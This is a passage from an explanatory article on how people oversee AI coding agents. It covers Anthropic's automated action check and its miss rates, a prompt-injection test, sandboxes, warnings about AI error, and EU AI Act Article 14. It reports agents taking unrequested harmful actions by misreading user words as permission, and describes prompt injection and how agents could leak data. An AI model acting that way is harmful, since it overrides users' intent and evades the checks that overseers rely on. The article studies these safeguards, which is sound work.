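| Attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

The check also blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The agent usually finds another way after a block, so a false alarm does little harm.

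The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to everyday work because it comes from real mistakes by agents trying to help. But it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what they meant, so asking them in such cases could provide information that even a better model might lack.

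Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This fits the tester study, but users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

A separate test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the check on. But only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded with the permission prompts and the check both off, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves.

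### Sandboxes and undo

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's own use. But Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and an agent that can write to a project's files can still change its code. Someone also has to maintain the sandbox by configuring it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

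The loss in the break-even rule is smaller when an action can be undone. Claude Code's automated check doesn't examine edits to files inside a project, because version control software keeps the old versions and people can review the changes later. If the company could restore its deleted customer records from last night's backup in an hour, the loss might be a few hundred dollars, too little to justify a one-minute question when 1 action in 1,000 is bad. Switching off the backups would then be one of the few commands worth asking about, although it destroys nothing by itself. Backups don't reduce the loss from a mistakenly sent email or a leaked password.

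### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes a few seconds to read once. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to sort pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about ten of them, always the ones with the same mix of cells. These are the students' error rates on those ten:

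| What students read beforehand | Errors when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| 20 percent of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80 percent of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |

The difference between the top and bottom groups became statistically clear in the second half of the AI-assisted task, as students who had read nothing about accuracy increasingly followed the AI. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. Neither statement made students noticeably worse when the AI was right.

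Students who had read nothing guessed afterward that the AI was wrong 22 percent of the time, which was close to the truth, yet they had followed it the most. So the warning probably didn't work by teaching people the error rate. It may have made them look for mistakes from the start.

In a second experiment with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes lowered people's error rate from about 30 to 17 percent on the samples the AI got wrong. But in a third experiment, people who got the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

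These are large benefits for a warning of a sentence or two, but the task took about 14 minutes and anyone who looked carefully could see the AI's mistakes. Skitka's reminders to verify the computer's instructions did not reliably help in a busier task. A company that warned reviewers honestly about a good agent would also have to tell them that perhaps 1 percent of its commands are wrong, which might reassure them instead. Still, a warning takes so little time that a company should probably try one before it requires a minute of typing on every action.

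### Routine actions and high-stakes ones

The case for replacing routine approval with an automated check is strong. In the tester study, adding the testers' decisions to the check's would have raised the share of planted commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If each click takes five seconds and 1 command in 1,000 is bad, having people click approve or reject in addition to the check would be worth the cost only if a bad command did more than about $22,000 of damage. Anthropic also reports that business users of the check complete about 25 percent more code changes, though those who adopted it may already have been more productive.

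Even so, Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. When Anthropic introduced the check, it described the change as clearly better for people who were skipping all prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

That advice assumes careful reviewers, and the tester study suggests that an approve button doesn't make reviewers careful. If a company wants a person's judgment on these actions, a forced response is more likely to be worthwhile here than anywhere else, because there are fewer actions to ask about, the losses are larger, and the reviewer may have information that the check lacks, such as what the user meant.

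However, the check makes bad actions rarer among those that reach the reviewer. If it removes 89 percent of them, their share falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000, and the loss needed to justify a one-minute question rises from $5,000 to about $45,000. A deleted production database could easily cost more than that, but most mistakes in a programming project would not. The mistakes that the check misses may also be harder to spot. Anthropic's testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed.

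### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Some companies will have to involve people whether or not it saves money. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

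Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it doesn't mention forced responses. Its closest requirement covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. It is therefore unclear whether an approve button that people click without reading would be enough.

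These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a week before that the EU postponed them with an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744. According to the National Law Review, the new date is December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The law firm VdA gives August 2, 2028, as the date for high-risk AI built into products. An agent that rejects job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that deletes inactive customers from a shop's database probably wouldn't.
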